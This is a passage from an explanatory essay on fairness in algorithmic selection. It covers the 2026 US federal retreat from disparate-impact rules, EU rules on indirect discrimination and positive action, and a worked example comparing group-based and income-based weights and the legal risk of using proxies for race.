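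Other agencies have followed. In June the Transportation Department announced that it was rescinding part of its civil rights rules, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). In July the Education Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules on race and national origin. The provisions had mattered most in school discipline cases, according to Ma (2026) in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*. In August the Federal Trade Commission abandoned disparate-impact cases, arguing that they exceeded its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

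Congress hasn't changed Title VII to match. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the Justice Department's opinion leaves private and state-law claims in place. The opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October the EEOC had asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines.

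As of late 2026, a worker may still sue over an algorithm's unequal results, but an employer who responds by considering race may face a discrimination claim for doing so. The EEOC has also withdrawn old guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans, Law360 reported in *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*. Former agency leaders consider the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

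### How European law differs

EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage. Kasy thinks these ideas imperfectly resemble his fairness and welfare paradigms. An employer accused of indirect discrimination has to show that its rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Showing that the rule is convenient isn't enough, and the worker doesn't have to prove intent.

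EU law also allows some favouring of a disadvantaged group, known as positive action. The EU's highest court has allowed employers to prefer a woman to an equally qualified man in jobs where women are under-represented, as long as they consider each candidate individually. But in *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified woman ahead of a better-qualified man, unless the difference in qualifications was too great. If the groups in the running example were women and men, an employer might be able to choose the woman when both have a 0.7 chance of success. It probably couldn't adopt a rule that puts women at 0.55 ahead of men at 0.7.

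In Europe, more accurate predictions don't always justify using group membership. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against charging men and women different insurance premiums, although sex predicts claims. Privacy law also restricts the use of data on race and ethnicity, so a firm might not know who belongs to which group. The AI Act makes a limited exception for developers who need such data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems.

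### What remains without group weights

A planner who can't use group weights can still choose a better outcome to predict. In the care-management study, the model that predicted illness selected more Black patients than the one that predicted total cost, and neither used race. The planner can also consider what happens to the people she rejects, if she has information about each person's alternatives.

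Weights on income or need are usually lawful too, since neither is a protected characteristic in most American law. Suppose that in the running example, at each chance of success, two of every ten people in group A and eight of every ten in group B have low incomes. The table compares a weight of 1.4 on group B with the same weight on low-income applicants in either group.

| Rule | Places for A and B | Low-income people admitted | Total successes |
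|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 30 and 20 | 22 | 38.0 |
| Weight of 1.4 on group B | 20 and 30 | 28 | 36.5 |
| Weight of 1.4 on low income | 24 and 26 | 32 | 36.7 |

Weighting applicants by income rather than by group replaces four better-off applicants from group B with four poor applicants from group A. Group B gets fewer places, but more poor people get in. That suits a planner who favoured group B because its members tend to be poor.

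If she favoured the group because of past injustice, the income weight is a poor substitute. A programme for people who can show that they or their families lost something through that injustice would fit that reason better, and would be easier to defend in court than a weight on everyone in a racial group.

Predictions may also become less accurate. If the records omit some of group B's successes, the planner can no longer adjust that group's estimates to compensate and would have to improve the records or find a fairer measure of success.

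A planner who wants to favour group B but can't use group membership may look for substitutes. In the earlier example of office jobs, 90% of group B lived in the south of the city. With a weight of 1.5 on group B, she would value each applicant by their chance of success and the probability, given their address and score, that they belong to the group. Her best plan would be to hire all 50 southerners, including 29 with low scores, and reject every high scorer in the north. Expected successes would fall from 40 to 34.2. This is the discriminating firm's method in reverse, and it can be illegal for the same reason, since a neutral rule adopted to favour a race may count as intentional discrimination.

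American law doesn't yet draw a clear line between such substitutes for race and a genuine concern for need. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to a Virginia school that had replaced its entrance exam with race-neutral rules, partly to become more diverse. That left in place a lower court's decision in the school's favour. But in 2025 the Justice Department warned recipients of federal money that it considers neutral criteria unlawful when chosen as proxies for race. An income weight of 1.4 will be easier to defend if the planner based it on evidence about what poverty does to people than if the planner adjusted it until group B had 26 places.
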